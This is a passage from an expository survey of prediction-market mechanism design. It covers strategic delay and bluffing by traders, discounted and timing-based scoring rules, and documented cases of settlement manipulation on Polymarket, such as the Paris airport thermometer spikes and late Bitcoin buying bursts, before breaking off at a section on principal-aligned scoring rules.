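Alice could have earned 0.347 by waiting. Bluffing is wasteful because it leaves the forecast at a price that is wrong even for somebody with no signal. After Alice moves the forecast to 0.5, the chance that she has a 1 is 0.75, so the chance that the event happens is 0.375. Anyone who understood her strategy could profit by moving the forecast to 0.375, and in this game Bob gets that profit.

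Gao and colleagues prove that this never happens in an equilibrium of the unrestricted game. They also determine what Alice does when her signal is independent of Bob's, which Chen and colleagues had left open. Her only equilibrium first move is to set the forecast to the prior probability, which reveals nothing. If the market is already there, she does not trade. If the coin market had opened at 0.5, she would move it to 0.25 whatever her coin showed, and would earn 0.131 without revealing her coin.

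For this to be an equilibrium, Alice must not be able to gain by surprising Bob with some other forecast r. Gao and colleagues construct a way for Bob to respond that prevents it. Applied to the coins, it has Bob move the forecast to 0 if he has a 0, and to 3r/(1 + 2r) if he has a 1. Alice's total expected profit is then

½ log[16(1 − r)(1 + 2r)/9],

whichever coin she has. This is largest at r = 0.25, where it equals 0.347. If she moves to 0 or to 0.5, it drops to 0.288. Bob's scepticism about unexpected trades is enough to keep her quiet.

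Gao and colleagues show that with more than two traders, each trader reveals nothing until the trader whose last turn comes just before theirs has made a final trade. In the worst equilibrium, everyone waits until their own last turn to reveal anything. The analysis suggests that if three traders could choose among ten turns, they would reveal nothing in the first seven.

The traders earn the same total whatever order they trade in, so delay does not increase the patron's expected bill. The closing forecast also still contains everything they know. But delay hurts a principal who needs the forecast earlier. A company that has to decide in March gets little from a market whose traders wait until just before it closes in June. Chen and colleagues propose reducing the payment for later trades to make waiting less attractive.

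### Signals that are partly substitutes and partly complements

A pair of informative signals cannot satisfy both independence assumptions, and many pairs satisfy neither. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) replaces the assumptions with definitions that cover any set of signals and any proper scoring rule. It starts from the convex function G, the expected score of an honest forecaster. The value of a signal is the average of G over the beliefs it might produce. Two signals are substitutes if the extra value of one falls as more of the other becomes known, and complements if it rises. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a glance at the sky are probably substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together.

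The definition of substitutes has to cover partly revealed signals, because a trader can reveal only part of what she knows. She might report only whether a number is high or low, or tell the truth with some probability and otherwise mislead. Chen and Waggoner call signals strong substitutes if the extra value of one falls as more of the other is known, even when the known part is a random function of that other signal. Every trading strategy is such a function, so this is the definition that matters in a market.

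If signals are strict, strong substitutes, traders rush to reveal what they know in every equilibrium. If signals are strict, strong complements, traders delay as long as possible in every equilibrium. When signals are not strong substitutes, there is some order of turns in which no equilibrium has every trader rushing. Likewise, when signals are not strong complements, there is some order of turns in which no equilibrium has every trader delaying.

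Whether signals are substitutes depends on both the signals and the scoring rule, so a principal might try to prevent delay by choosing a different rule. Chen and Waggoner looked for a general way to do this and report mostly negative results, including that no method turns every set of signals into substitutes.

For a case between the extremes, suppose Alice and Bob in the coin example also both see a third coin, and the market forecasts that coin together with the original event. Their signals about the third coin are perfect substitutes, worth 0.693 to whoever trades on them first, while their private coins are still complements. Alice expects 0.909 if she reveals everything at once and 0.347 if she waits to reveal anything, because Bob then takes the profit from the third coin. Her best strategy is to reveal the third coin immediately and keep her private coin secret, for an expected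 1.040. Chen and Waggoner use a similar combination to show that signals can look like substitutes as a whole while some of their parts are complements.

A trader can reveal even a single yes-or-no signal in parts. Kong and Schoenebeck mention their earlier work in which a trader with one bit of information does best to release some of it immediately and the rest at the end. Gao and colleagues find that partial release is also possible in the three-turn game when Alice's signal has two values and is statistically dependent on Bob's both before and after the outcome is known. If an equilibrium exists, Alice reports honestly, waits, or randomizes. When she randomizes, she always forecasts r with one signal, and with the other she sometimes forecasts r and sometimes reports her true belief. A forecast of r then leaves Bob unsure which signal she has.

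### Alice's first trade as persuasion

Economists study the problem of choosing how much to reveal in the theory of Bayesian persuasion, where a sender chooses a rule for what to disclose, and a receiver who knows the rule draws conclusions and acts. The sender could be, for example, a prosecutor who decides in advance which tests to order and must report the results to the judge. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that Alice's first trade can be treated as a sender's choice in this theory.

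Let w be the probability Bob assigns, after seeing Alice's trade, to her having a 1 (or a "yes" signal in the 80 percent example). Bob knows the rule Alice uses to choose her trade, so she cannot mislead him on average, and w must average 0.5 over all her possible trades. She can only choose how widely w varies around 0.5. The table gives Bob's expected profit at different values of w, assuming Alice sets the forecast to the correct probability given what her trade reveals.

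| w | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's profit, coins | 0 | 0.096 | 0.216 | 0.380 | 0.693 |
| Bob's profit, 80 percent signals | 0.126 | 0.176 | 0.193 | 0.176 | 0.126 |

Alice wants Bob's average profit to be as low as possible. In the coin example, if she reports honestly, w becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability and Bob's average profit is 0.347. If she stays silent, w remains at 0.5 and his profit is 0.216. Bob's profit is a convex function of w in this example, so any information she reveals raises his average. With the 80 percent signals the function is concave, and she does best by revealing everything, which spreads w as widely as possible. If the function is convex in some places and concave in others, she may do best by revealing only part of her signal.

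In the theory of persuasion the sender is bound by her rule, but Alice can secretly use a different one. Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that this makes almost no difference. Suppose Bob expects some rule other than Alice's best one, and she switches to the best rule without telling him. Even if he knew about the switch, he would earn less than before, because her best rule is the one that minimises his profit. Since he doesn't know, he misreads her trades and earns even less. The traders' combined profit is fixed, so Alice gains from the switch, and the rule Bob expected cannot have been part of an equilibrium. The proof makes technical adjustments to ensure that an equilibrium exists and that Alice can read Bob's signal, so it shows that her best rule is close to an approximate equilibrium, with an error that can be as small as one likes.

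The calculation becomes a linear program that chooses probabilities for a grid of possible beliefs, subject to the beliefs having the right average. Anunrojwong and colleagues give methods that efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when Alice has a small, fixed number of possible signals, or when Bob has few possible signals and there are few outcomes. They do not have an efficient method for the general case, which casts some doubt on equilibrium as a prediction of what people do. Traders may find a good strategy by trial and error, but in a complicated market they are unlikely to calculate the best one.

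### Agreement without shared knowledge

Traders sometimes fail to combine what they know even when neither is trying to hide anything. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin again, but the event now happens if exactly one coin shows heads. The market opens at 0.5, and seeing their own coin leaves each trader's belief at 0.5. They agree with each other and have no reason to trade, though together they know whether the event will happen. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus.

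When traders' signals are conditionally independent, a market near agreement has provably absorbed nearly all of their information. Such signals are substitutes, so together they are worth at most the sum of their separate values. If none of n traders could expect to earn more than ε from their own signal, then all their remaining information together is worth at most nε. There is no such guarantee with complements, and the market may still be missing a great deal of information when trading has nearly stopped.

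The example depends on its exact probabilities, but changing them slightly makes the problem of delay worse. Suppose each coin lands heads 51 percent of the time. If Alice trades first and honestly, she moves the forecast to 0.49 or 0.51, and Bob can infer exactly what her coin showed. Alice expects to earn about 0.0002 from her trade, while Bob expects to earn 0.693 from his. Neither trader therefore wants to go first, even though two honest trades would be enough for the market to reach the truth.

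Theorems about these markets usually assume that different signals lead to different forecasts, so that traders can infer one another's signals from the price. This excludes the case where two signals lead to exactly the same forecast. Anunrojwong and colleagues handle that case by having Bob encode his signal in a tiny change to his forecast, which costs him almost nothing. This works mathematically, but real traders would need to agree on the code beforehand.

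### What the traders have to know

All these results assume that the traders share a prior and know the joint distribution of the signals and the event. In the coin example, Bob can infer from a forecast of 0.5 that Alice has a 1 only because he knows that she tossed one fair coin and that the event requires two heads. In a real market, he might wonder whether she has inside knowledge, has misread the news or just likes to gamble. The more explanations he allows for, the less he can learn from her trades, and the harder it is for her to predict how he will respond to a bluff.

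Alice has to know whether Bob's information is a substitute for hers, which can be hard to judge. In the election example, votes cause the result, which suggests that they are complements. But voters also respond to the same economy and the same scandals, so their votes are not independent, and one person's change of mind is evidence about other people's. This makes the argument for delay weaker than the simple model implies, and may even reverse it.

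Alice can wait safely in the three-turn game because she knows that she will trade last and that nobody else has her signal. If another trader had seen her coin, the two would race to trade on it. Chen and colleagues note that when all traders have the same information, they should use it immediately. Delay is therefore most likely when a few people each hold unique information and can count on trading just before the close. The game also assumes that Alice has no stake in any other market, since such a stake could give her a reason to mislead Bob even when their signals are substitutes.

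Gao and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Lian Jian and Rahul Sami in which participants traded under a market scoring rule with either conditionally or unconditionally independent signals. When the order of turns was fixed in advance and known to everyone, participants behaved as Chen and colleagues had predicted. Knowing the order makes it easiest for a trader to work out who will act on her trade and whether she will get another turn.

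## Payment schemes that reward prompt reports

Chen and colleagues proposed paying less for later trades. Their discounted LMSR uses a factor δ between 0 and 1. A trader who makes the i-th trade and moves the forecast from p to q receives

δ^(i−1) · (log q − log p)

if the event happens, and the same expression with 1 − q and 1 − p if it does not. The discount depends on the order of trades and not on the outcome, so a trader who considers only the present trade still does best to be honest. The impatient forecasters whom Hoga and Lehmann studied face a different discount, which gives one outcome more weight than the other.

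In the example where the event requires two heads, Alice expects 0.216 from trading honestly at once and 0.347 from waiting until the third trade. If δ is 0.7, the third trade counts 0.49 times as much as the first, so waiting brings only 0.170 and trading at once is better. Bluffing is harder to stop, because Alice's possible profit from deceiving a trusting Bob is unlimited, and discounting cannot make it finite. Chen and colleagues accept that bluffing can survive in equilibrium, but they prove that it cannot keep the market from the right forecast for long.

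### Why the discounted market converges

Let Dₙ be the expected relative entropy between the forecast that pools all the traders' information and the market's forecast after n trades. In the ordinary LMSR, each trade's expected profit equals the resulting fall in D, so Dₙ is also the expected profit still to be made.

The proof covers two traders with independent signals who take turns, and the discount applies once per round, after each of Bob's trades. Alice can always secure the profit from an honest first trade. Bob, trading second, can secure at least what he would have earned by trading first. Chen and colleagues divide the sum of these two amounts by D₀, the profit from the pooled information, and call the result the complementarity coefficient, C. C is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. For the two coins, C is 0.432/0.562, or 0.77.

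Together, then, the traders must expect at least C · D₀. Any profit they leave for after round k is worth at most δ^k of its original value, so if they kept too much information back they could not both reach their minimum. This gives

D₂ₖ ≤ D₀(1 − C) / (1 − δ^k).

The same argument applies to the rest of the game from any later point, which turns the bound into an exponential one:

Dₙ ≤ D₀ · δ^(an), where a = log(1 + C) / (4 log(1/C)).

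Here C is the lowest value the coefficient takes during trading. In the coin game it never drops below 0.76, whatever partial information the traders have revealed, so a is about 0.53. The formula then guarantees that D falls to a tenth of its starting value within about 42 trades if δ is 0.9, and within about 435 if δ is 0.99. The guarantee weakens as C approaches zero. The theorem excludes C = 0, which occurs when traders forecast whether exactly one coin shows heads, because knowing either coin alone is then worth nothing.

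### Discounting forecasts instead of trades

Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, attaches the discount to each forecast according to when somebody made it. If k(t) is the weight at time t, a trader who replaces forecast p′, made at t′, with forecast p receives

k(t) · S(p, outcome) − k(t′) · S(p′, outcome).

The intermediate payments still cancel, so the patron's expected loss stays bounded. Alice does best by reporting honestly if her first forecast has enough weight relative to Bob's, because a lie then costs her more than it earns.

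Suppose the coin game uses the quadratic score, and let w be the weight of Bob's forecast relative to Alice's first one. If Alice has a 0, she expects 0.0625 from honesty, 0.125w from waiting, and 0.5w − 0.1875 from pretending to have a 1. Honesty is therefore her best option when w is below one half, and the same holds if she has a 1. Under the logarithmic score, no discount is steep enough to make honesty best.

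Ban also works out the case where Alice and Bob each have an estimate of some quantity, such as a company's earnings, with normally distributed errors. Suppose the two estimates are equally accurate and nobody knows anything else. Under the logarithmic score, Alice is honest without any discount as long as the correlation ρ between the errors is at least −0.5. Below that, the errors tend to offset each other, so the two estimates together are far more accurate than either alone, and she prefers to wait or mislead. The ratio of weights that restores honesty is 1/(2(1 + ρ)), which is 2.5 at a correlation of −0.8 and 25 at −0.98. At −1 no discount works. Under the quadratic score, honesty is never her best policy without a discount.

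In the coin game with the quadratic score, the earlier discount rule of Chen and colleagues also makes honesty the best strategy once the third trade counts less than half as much as the first. According to Ban, their rule fails to secure honesty because it scales the old and new scores by the same factor, but in this game the steepness of the discount matters more than its form.

Ban's version pays a trader for repeating the current forecast after its weight has dropped, because both scores are negative or zero. If the forecast is 0.5 and the weight falls from 1 to 0.5, repeating it earns 0.347 under the logarithmic score, more than the first trader in the 80 percent example expects to earn for real information. Ban calls this ugly but minor, since the total payout is still bounded.

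The principal also has to choose the discount without knowing how the traders' information is related. Ban suggests lowering the weight with each forecast instead of each day, so that it drops fastest when many people are trading. He also suggests restoring it at random, unannounced times. He thinks the discount matters most just after a shock such as an earnings warning, when every analyst has private views on the same news.

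Two simpler schemes in the same paper encourage honest reports but not prompt ones. One pays everybody the score of the final forecast, which gives nobody a reason to hurry and attracts people who know nothing. The other pays each trader the lowest of their own scores, so nobody wants to forecast twice. Limiting traders to one forecast can cause the delay that the principal wanted to avoid, because they have to decide when to make it. *When should an expert make a prediction?* (Azar, Ban and Mansour, 2016) points out that experts who agree with the market gain almost nothing by speaking, and may do better to wait until their views differ from the market's, even though their advantage fades with time. In a related model where experts may predict repeatedly, *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) proves that they do best to predict truthfully in every period open to them.

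### Making the order irrelevant

In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) set a more demanding standard, that honesty should be best for a trader even if others lie. They identify three conditions that are necessary and together sufficient for honest, immediate reports in an ordinary scoring-rule market. Traders must report in a fixed order. Each may report only once, and may influence the others only through that report. Each must also expect that considering other people's views will not make their own forecast worse.

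Their example is a market, opening at 0.5, on whether a software company will release a product in March or June. One trader believes that March has probability 0.4, and a colleague would report 0.7. She expects to earn 0.020 by trading before the colleague and 0.192 by trading after. If she may trade twice, she can expect a total of 0.378 by moving the forecast to 0.51, which leads the colleague to report 0.8, and then moving it to 0.4. These gains assume that she learns nothing from the colleague's forecast, whereas Alice and Bob would each treat the other's forecast as evidence.

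So that traders need not report in a fixed order, Ghoneim and Williamson pay each trader as if she had reported right after the forecast that maximizes her expected profit. The first trader then earns 0.192 no matter when she reports, so she gains nothing by waiting. In a second design, meant to stop traders from misleading one another, each trader reports both a final forecast and the private estimate she held before hearing from anyone else. This design counts only each trader's last forecast and compares it with another trader's private estimate.

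In both designs the payments no longer cancel, and the market's worst-case loss is the number of traders times the largest possible gap between two scores. Under the quadratic score, an ordinary market that opens at 0.5 can lose at most 0.25, but a market using either design with 100 traders could lose 100. Under the logarithmic score, the loss is unlimited even with one trader, unless the market bars extreme forecasts. Ghoneim and Williamson argue that no cheaper scheme can drop the conditions.

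Their final design, meant to need none of the three conditions, does not work. It scores a trader's final forecast and private estimate separately and, once the outcome is known, pays whichever amount is higher. A trader can therefore submit 1 for one and 0 for the other, so that one is sure to be perfect. If everybody else reported 0.5, this earns 0.25 for certain under the quadratic score, while a trader who honestly submits 0.7 for both expects 0.04. Ban doubts that any design can meet the standard, because a trader who knows that another is lying should correct for the lie. His own designs make honesty the best strategy only when the other traders are honest.

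### When the first report is worth too little or too much

Prompt reports are not always worth what it takes to get them. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) shows that an ordinary market can reward the first report too little in one case and too much in another.

In the first case, an event has a prior probability of 0.02, and each trader's signal is wrong 20 percent of the time, with independent errors. The table gives the average improvement in the quadratic score from each successive honest report.

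| Report | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 0.0008 | 0.0021 | 0.0031 | 0.0026 |

One "yes" signal raises the probability only from 2 to 7.5 percent, which hardly affects the score. A second raises it to 25 percent and a third to 57 percent. A trader who expects to be first therefore prefers to let others report first. This delay is due to the scoring rule, because the signals are conditionally independent, which makes them substitutes under the logarithmic score, and the first report would then be worth the most.

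In the second case, every signal reveals the outcome, so one report is enough and the first trader to make it collects the whole reward of 1. Suppose there are three traders, and each can spend up to 1/3 on research and finds the answer with probability three times the amount spent. If several find it, chance decides who reports first. When all three spend 1/3, each collects 1/3 on average, and none of them gains by spending less. Together they spend 1 to obtain an answer worth 1, leaving no surplus. If each spent 0.14, they would sometimes fail to find the answer, but their combined surplus would average 0.385.

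Such races occur in practice. "Courtsiders" attend tennis matches and send the score to bettors a few seconds before the broadcast shows it, and the US Open once ejected 20 of them. A $300 million cable between New York and Chicago was also useful to traders because it cut the round trip for a message from 14.5 to 13.1 milliseconds.

The Fair Prediction Market is for a principal who has a single deadline and does not care who reports first. Traders state how strongly their evidence favours each outcome, and the market combines their statements into one forecast. The market pays each trader the final forecast's score minus the score of the forecast without that trader's report, as if each had reported last. In the race example, a trader then earns 1 only if the other two find nothing. When each spends 0.14, the other two find nothing a third of the time, and an extra cent of research brings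 in one cent on average. No trader gains by spending more, so spending stops rising at the level that is best for the group.

The Marginal Value Prediction Market is for information that loses value over time. The principal chooses a function h(t) for how much an accurate forecast is worth at each moment. A trader receives

∫ [S(forecast at t) − S(forecast at t without this trader's report)] h(t) dt.

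A trader who delays gives up the part of this sum that covers the delay. Reporting first earns money only until someone else reports the same information. If a second trader reports the same tennis score three seconds later, the market pays the first trader for three seconds of greater accuracy and the second trader nothing. In simulations by Schoenebeck and colleagues, traders in an ordinary market spent as much on information that would arrive too late to be useful as on useful information, while traders in this market spent nothing on late information.

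Both markets have an equilibrium in which traders are honest and spend the amount that is best for everyone together, among arrangements that treat all traders alike. The principal does not need to know how accurate the signals are or how hard they are to obtain. The proofs assume that all traders have equally good, conditionally independent signals, that extra effort brings diminishing returns, and that each trader reports once. The markets can be expensive. With three reports in the 2 percent example, the Fair Prediction Market pays each trader 0.0031 on average, or 0.0093 in total, for an improvement of 0.0060.

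### Paying one forecaster to keep looking

A single analyst has no one to race, but may stop working early. In *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, Li and Libgober (2023) study an analyst who can search for evidence over several periods, at a fixed cost per period. The principal sees neither the work nor the evidence. She can only promise a reward between 0 and 1, such as a chance of a public endorsement, that depends on the analyst's report and the outcome. She does not mind when the report arrives, but Li and Libgober ask whether she can get more work from the analyst by making the reward depend on the report's timing.

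Suppose the analyst believes the event has probability 0.4, and finding nothing lowers that probability. The contract pays 1 for a correct "yes" and 0.67 for a correct "no". Without any work, either guess has an expected payment of 0.4, and this equality gives the analyst the most to gain from learning. After fruitless searching lowers the probability to 0.3, the expected payment for "no" is 0.47, so the analyst is tempted to stop searching and guess "no". Lowering the reward for a correct "no" to 0.43 makes the two expected payments equal again.

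The principal cannot do this with one report at the end, because an analyst who had worked for a long time could still choose the earlier, more generous terms. She also cannot keep the analyst working by raising rewards over time, because the analyst could idle and then claim a late discovery, or hold back an early discovery until it paid more.

A single final report is often enough, however. Li and Libgober prove that it induces as much work as any timing contract in three situations: when finding nothing leaves the belief unchanged, when any evidence settles the question, and when only one kind of evidence can turn up, such as a red flag in a company's accounts. If evidence is conclusive, for example, an analyst who keeps working earns the reward for a correct "no" whenever the event doesn't happen, so raising that reward encourages work at least as much as it encourages idleness. If evidence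 can mislead, an analyst who works sometimes says "yes" by mistake and misses the reward, while one who idles and says "no" still gets it.

Timing contracts do better than a single final report when evidence can point either way without being conclusive, the belief drifts slowly and the search can last long enough. Consider a ten-period example in which the prior probability of the event is 2/3. In each period, evidence for "yes" turns up with probability 1/3 if the event will happen and 1/10 if it will not, and evidence for "no" turns up with probability 1/10 if the event will happen and 1/5 if it will not. If a period of work costs between 0.041 and 0.049, a timing contract can keep the analyst searching for all ten periods, but a single final report cannot. This range is narrow, and with only two periods there is no cost at which only the timing contract works. For many principals, a simple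 scoring rule at the deadline will do almost as well.

### Speed against effort

In the discounted markets, traders are assumed to have their information already. If they have to pay for it, a discount that encourages early trading also discourages later research. Suppose that a signal in the 80 percent example costs 0.1 to collect. The first trader in an ordinary LMSR expects to earn 0.193 from it and will buy it. Once the discount has halved the value of a trade, the expected gain is 0.096, and nobody buys the signal even if no new information has reached the market. Restoring the full weight from time to time, as Ban suggests, would make research worthwhile again, but traders who expected this would have a reason to wait for it.

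Li and Libgober also lower rewards over time, but more selectively. In the contract they use to prove that timing can help, a correct "yes" always pays 1, and the reward declines only for "no", the answer an idle analyst would come to prefer. A general discount would also reduce the reward for genuine late discoveries. To make selective cuts, the principal must know which way the belief drifts when the search finds nothing, and how fast.

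The Marginal Value Prediction Market pays for both speed and effort, at rates set by what the forecast is worth to the principal at each moment. But its traders decide at the start how much to spend and report only once, so it gives no guarantee for an investigation that lasts months and produces several findings.

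## Traders who change the outcome, from a Paris thermometer to Bitcoin contracts

The traders and analysts discussed so far could choose when to report but, as McCarthy assumed, could not influence the event. That assumption does not always hold on real-money prediction markets, where a trader who can change the outcome, or the instrument that records it, can profit without private information.

### A thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

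Polymarket runs daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026 it settled them using one automatic sensor that the French weather service, Météo-France, has at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 6 April the reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C. According to Euronews (2026), one trader had bet heavily that the temperature would exceed 21°C when most people expected 18°C, and made almost €30,000.

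A second spike followed on 15 April. The temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9°C, then jumped to 21.9°C in twelve minutes while the humidity plunged, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a trader with the username xX25Xx had bet $119 against the expected temperature and made a profit of $21,398. Those figures imply a price of about half a cent for a share that paid one dollar, or a chance of winning of roughly 1 in 180. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the jump. The trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

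If somebody heated the sensor, the method is unknown, though forum users guessed that it was a lighter or a battery-powered hair dryer. Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data-processing system. On 19 April Polymarket switched to a sensor at Paris–Le Bourget airport. The authorities were still investigating on 23 April, and there seem to have been no reports of an arrest or charge since.

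The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets. The new sensor is also a single instrument, so the switch does little to prevent another attempt. The consequences could also have reached beyond the bettors. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomalies, told Insurance Journal that pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for takeoffs and landings.

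Traders can also try to influence a person who reports the outcome. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who said that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes.

### Knowing the outcome and causing it

Insiders also win bets at long odds, and a record of the bets may not show whether the winner knew the outcome or caused it. Halvorsen (2026), in *Ballon d'Or organizer files complaint over Polymarket bets*, reports that twelve accounts made about $200,000 by betting on the exact top five in the 2026 Ballon d'Or, football's award for the year's best player. The organiser, Groupe Amaury, filed a complaint. NPR lists suspected insider bets on the ousting of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and on Joe Biden's pardons in his final hours as US president. In such cases, people usually suspect that somebody learned early what would happen anyway.

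An insider who trades on what they have learned about an event's probability moves the forecast towards the truth. This helps a principal who only wants an accurate number, although the other traders lose money and the leak itself may be harmful. Manipulation can also leave the final forecast accurate, but only because the manipulator has changed the event, or the official record of it, to match the bet. To tell the two apart, one has to ask whether the result would have been the same if the trader had held no position.

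Some people both know more than the public about an outcome and can influence it. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, give the example of a congressional staffer before a vote. They point out that traders sometimes have useful information because of their influence.

Manipulating the outcome also differs from pushing a market's price to a false level without affecting the event, and from influencing the event only by publishing a forecast, as when a forecast of a bank run helps start one.

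### Pushing the price of Bitcoin

Traders can also influence an outcome through an ordinary transaction such as buying Bitcoin, which is less obviously tampering than heating an official thermometer. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays one dollar if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. A trader who holds this "up" contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to raise the price to its starting level or above. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) finds strong signs that traders did this.

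The settlement price came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Traders who exploit price gaps keep prices on the exchanges close together, so moving the price on Binance, the largest exchange, also moves the combined price. A trader trying to change the outcome only has to outweigh other orders for a few seconds, and a small move can be enough, because half the time Bitcoin ends the window within 0.066 percent of its starting price. The effort may therefore be worthwhile even though the Polymarket contract is small. In a typical window, about 105,000 one-dollar shares changed hands on Polymarket, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance.

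Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance from July to October 2025, before Polymarket offered any such contracts, with trading in the eight weeks after the launch of five-minute contracts. The imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50 percent relative to the rest of the window. The increase was concentrated in windows where moving Bitcoin's price could decide the result. In the roughly 6 percent of windows where the contract cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in the others.

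Part of the final price move also reversed within ten seconds of the close, about a quarter of it in the near-even windows and a tenth in the rest. A price that moves because of real news should stay at its new level, so the reversals suggest that traders were pushing the price rather than acting on inside knowledge.

Dai and colleagues label a window as manipulated if trading in its last ten seconds, compared with the rest of the window, was among the most lopsided 10 percent. When the late burst went against a side whose market price implied at least a 90 percent chance of winning, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in normal windows. This shows that large late orders can reverse a near-certain result, but not why traders placed them, because a big sale lowers the price whatever the motive.

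Dai and colleagues doubt the innocent explanation that traders who had sold "up" contracts were buying Bitcoin to hedge their risk. They argue that a nearly settled contract hardly responds to Bitcoin's price, so its seller has little to hedge. A hedger would also buy gradually as the risk built up, whereas these orders arrived in a burst at the end.

### Who gained and who lost

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so every account's profit is visible. Dai and colleagues classify an account as a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them. Of about 243,000 accounts, 821 meet this definition. The table shows profits between the launch and 8 April 2026.

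| Accounts | Manipulated windows | Normal windows |
|---|---|---|
| 821 classed as manipulators | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| 227 market makers | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| All others, mostly retail traders | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

Luck could produce the pattern in the first row, so it does not prove that these accounts profited only from manipulation. Choosing accounts by their profits in certain windows selects lucky traders as well as manipulators, and lucky traders would also roughly break even outside those windows. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that luck or unrelated information could explain some of the profits. The blockchain does not show who placed the orders on Binance, and the figures leave out fees and the cost of the pushes. The $8.2 million is therefore a rough estimate of what manipulators gained.

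Ordinary buyers can lose even when nobody manipulates the price in their window. In a model by Dai and colleagues, Bitcoin dealers know that a late buyer may be a manipulator, so they treat a late purchase as weaker evidence of Bitcoin's value and raise their price by less. Suppose an early sale has taken the price below the line. A late purchase by an ordinary trader would bring the price back to the line if there were no manipulators, but the dealers' smaller increase leaves it below.

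In the paper's numerical example, a buyer pays 50 cents for an "up" contract that pays out 47 percent of the time. The model's formulas imply that manipulators make only about 4 percent of the purchases. Nearly three-quarters of the ordinary buyers' loss goes to the market maker, who quotes the contract's price and does not manipulate anything. Bitcoin's price at the close also becomes a less reliable guide to its value, because some late orders carry no information.

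### What happened when Polymarket changed the rule

The first version of the paper appeared on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. On 30 July Polymarket announced it would settle the contracts on an average price. The five-minute contract used a 30-second average from 7 August and a 60-second average from 14 August. A push in the last ten seconds moves a 60-second average a sixth as far as it moves the final price.

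The late bursts largely disappeared, and those that remained no longer helped the side they favoured. Traders do not seem to have adapted by spreading their orders over the whole minute. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts met the definition of a manipulator and made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. In the 79 days from 14 August, the same accounts made $8,000. This fall in profits is weak evidence by itself, because accounts that had only been lucky would not have repeated their profits either. But luck cannot explain why trading on Binance changed when Polymarket altered its rule, which makes the case for manipulation much stronger.

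A longer window also helps. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract originally settled on a single price too, but it raised the imbalance in the last ten seconds by only about 7 percent and had no detectable effect on the price. Over fifteen minutes, Bitcoin usually moves too far from its starting price for a late push on the price to decide the result.

### Scoring rules that do not reward harm

A single forecaster under a proper scoring rule faces the same temptation. Suppose an engineer is scored by the quadratic rule on her forecast of a power cut. If she honestly reports her belief p, her expected score is G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 when p is 0.6. She can score 0 by causing the power cut and reporting 1, or by preventing it and reporting 0, so the rule rewards certainty regardless of which outcome is harmful. When p is above 0.5, G is rising, so even a small increase in the probability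 of a power cut raises her expected score. Making the power cut certain raises it for any p between 0 and 1.

The principal can correct this by charging the engineer 2 if the power cut happens. The charge does not depend on her report, so honesty remains her best policy. Her expected score becomes

G(p) = −p(1 − p) − 2p = p² − 3p.

The slope is 2p − 3, which is negative for every probability.

| Honest belief | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
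|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score, no charge | 0 | −0.21 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Expected score, charge of 2 | 0 | −0.81 | −1.44 | −2 |

An engineer who believes the power cut has a probability of 0.6 now loses by causing it and gains by preventing it. A charge of 1 would have been just enough to remove the incentive to cause it. Her expected score is never above zero, so she would refuse the job without a flat fee. A fee of 2 raises her expected payment to (1 − p)(2 − p), which is never negative.

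The slope of G also measures her temptation to influence the outcome after she has reported p, because her score is G′(p) higher if the event happens than if it does not. Under the logarithmic score, this difference is log(p/(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1, so no fixed charge is large enough for every report. With a charge of 2, the principal would have to bar reports above 0.88.

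Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo solved the general problem in 2009, in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if no agent can gain by taking an action that makes the principal worse off. Let u(p) be the principal's expected benefit when the outcomes have probabilities p. A proper scoring rule is principal-aligned exactly when

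G(p) = g(u(p)),

where g is convex and never decreasing. In other words, the forecaster's expected payment may depend only on how well the principal expects to do, and it must not fall when the principal's prospects improve.

The principal can still elicit the full forecast when there are two outcomes, but an aligned rule elicits less information when there are three or more. Suppose a product launch is worth 10 to the company if it is on time, 4 if it is late and 0 if it is cancelled. A launch that is sure to be late is then worth the same, on average, as a gamble with a 40 percent chance of launching on time and a 60 percent chance of cancellation. If the rule paid more for the gamble, an employee who foresaw a delay could profit by creating a similar gamble worth slightly less than 4. An aligned rule therefore has to pay the same for both forecasts on average. It can elicit the expected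 value of the launch, but it gives the employee no reason to reveal whether the project faces a delay or possible cancellation.

### Why alignment costs more in a market

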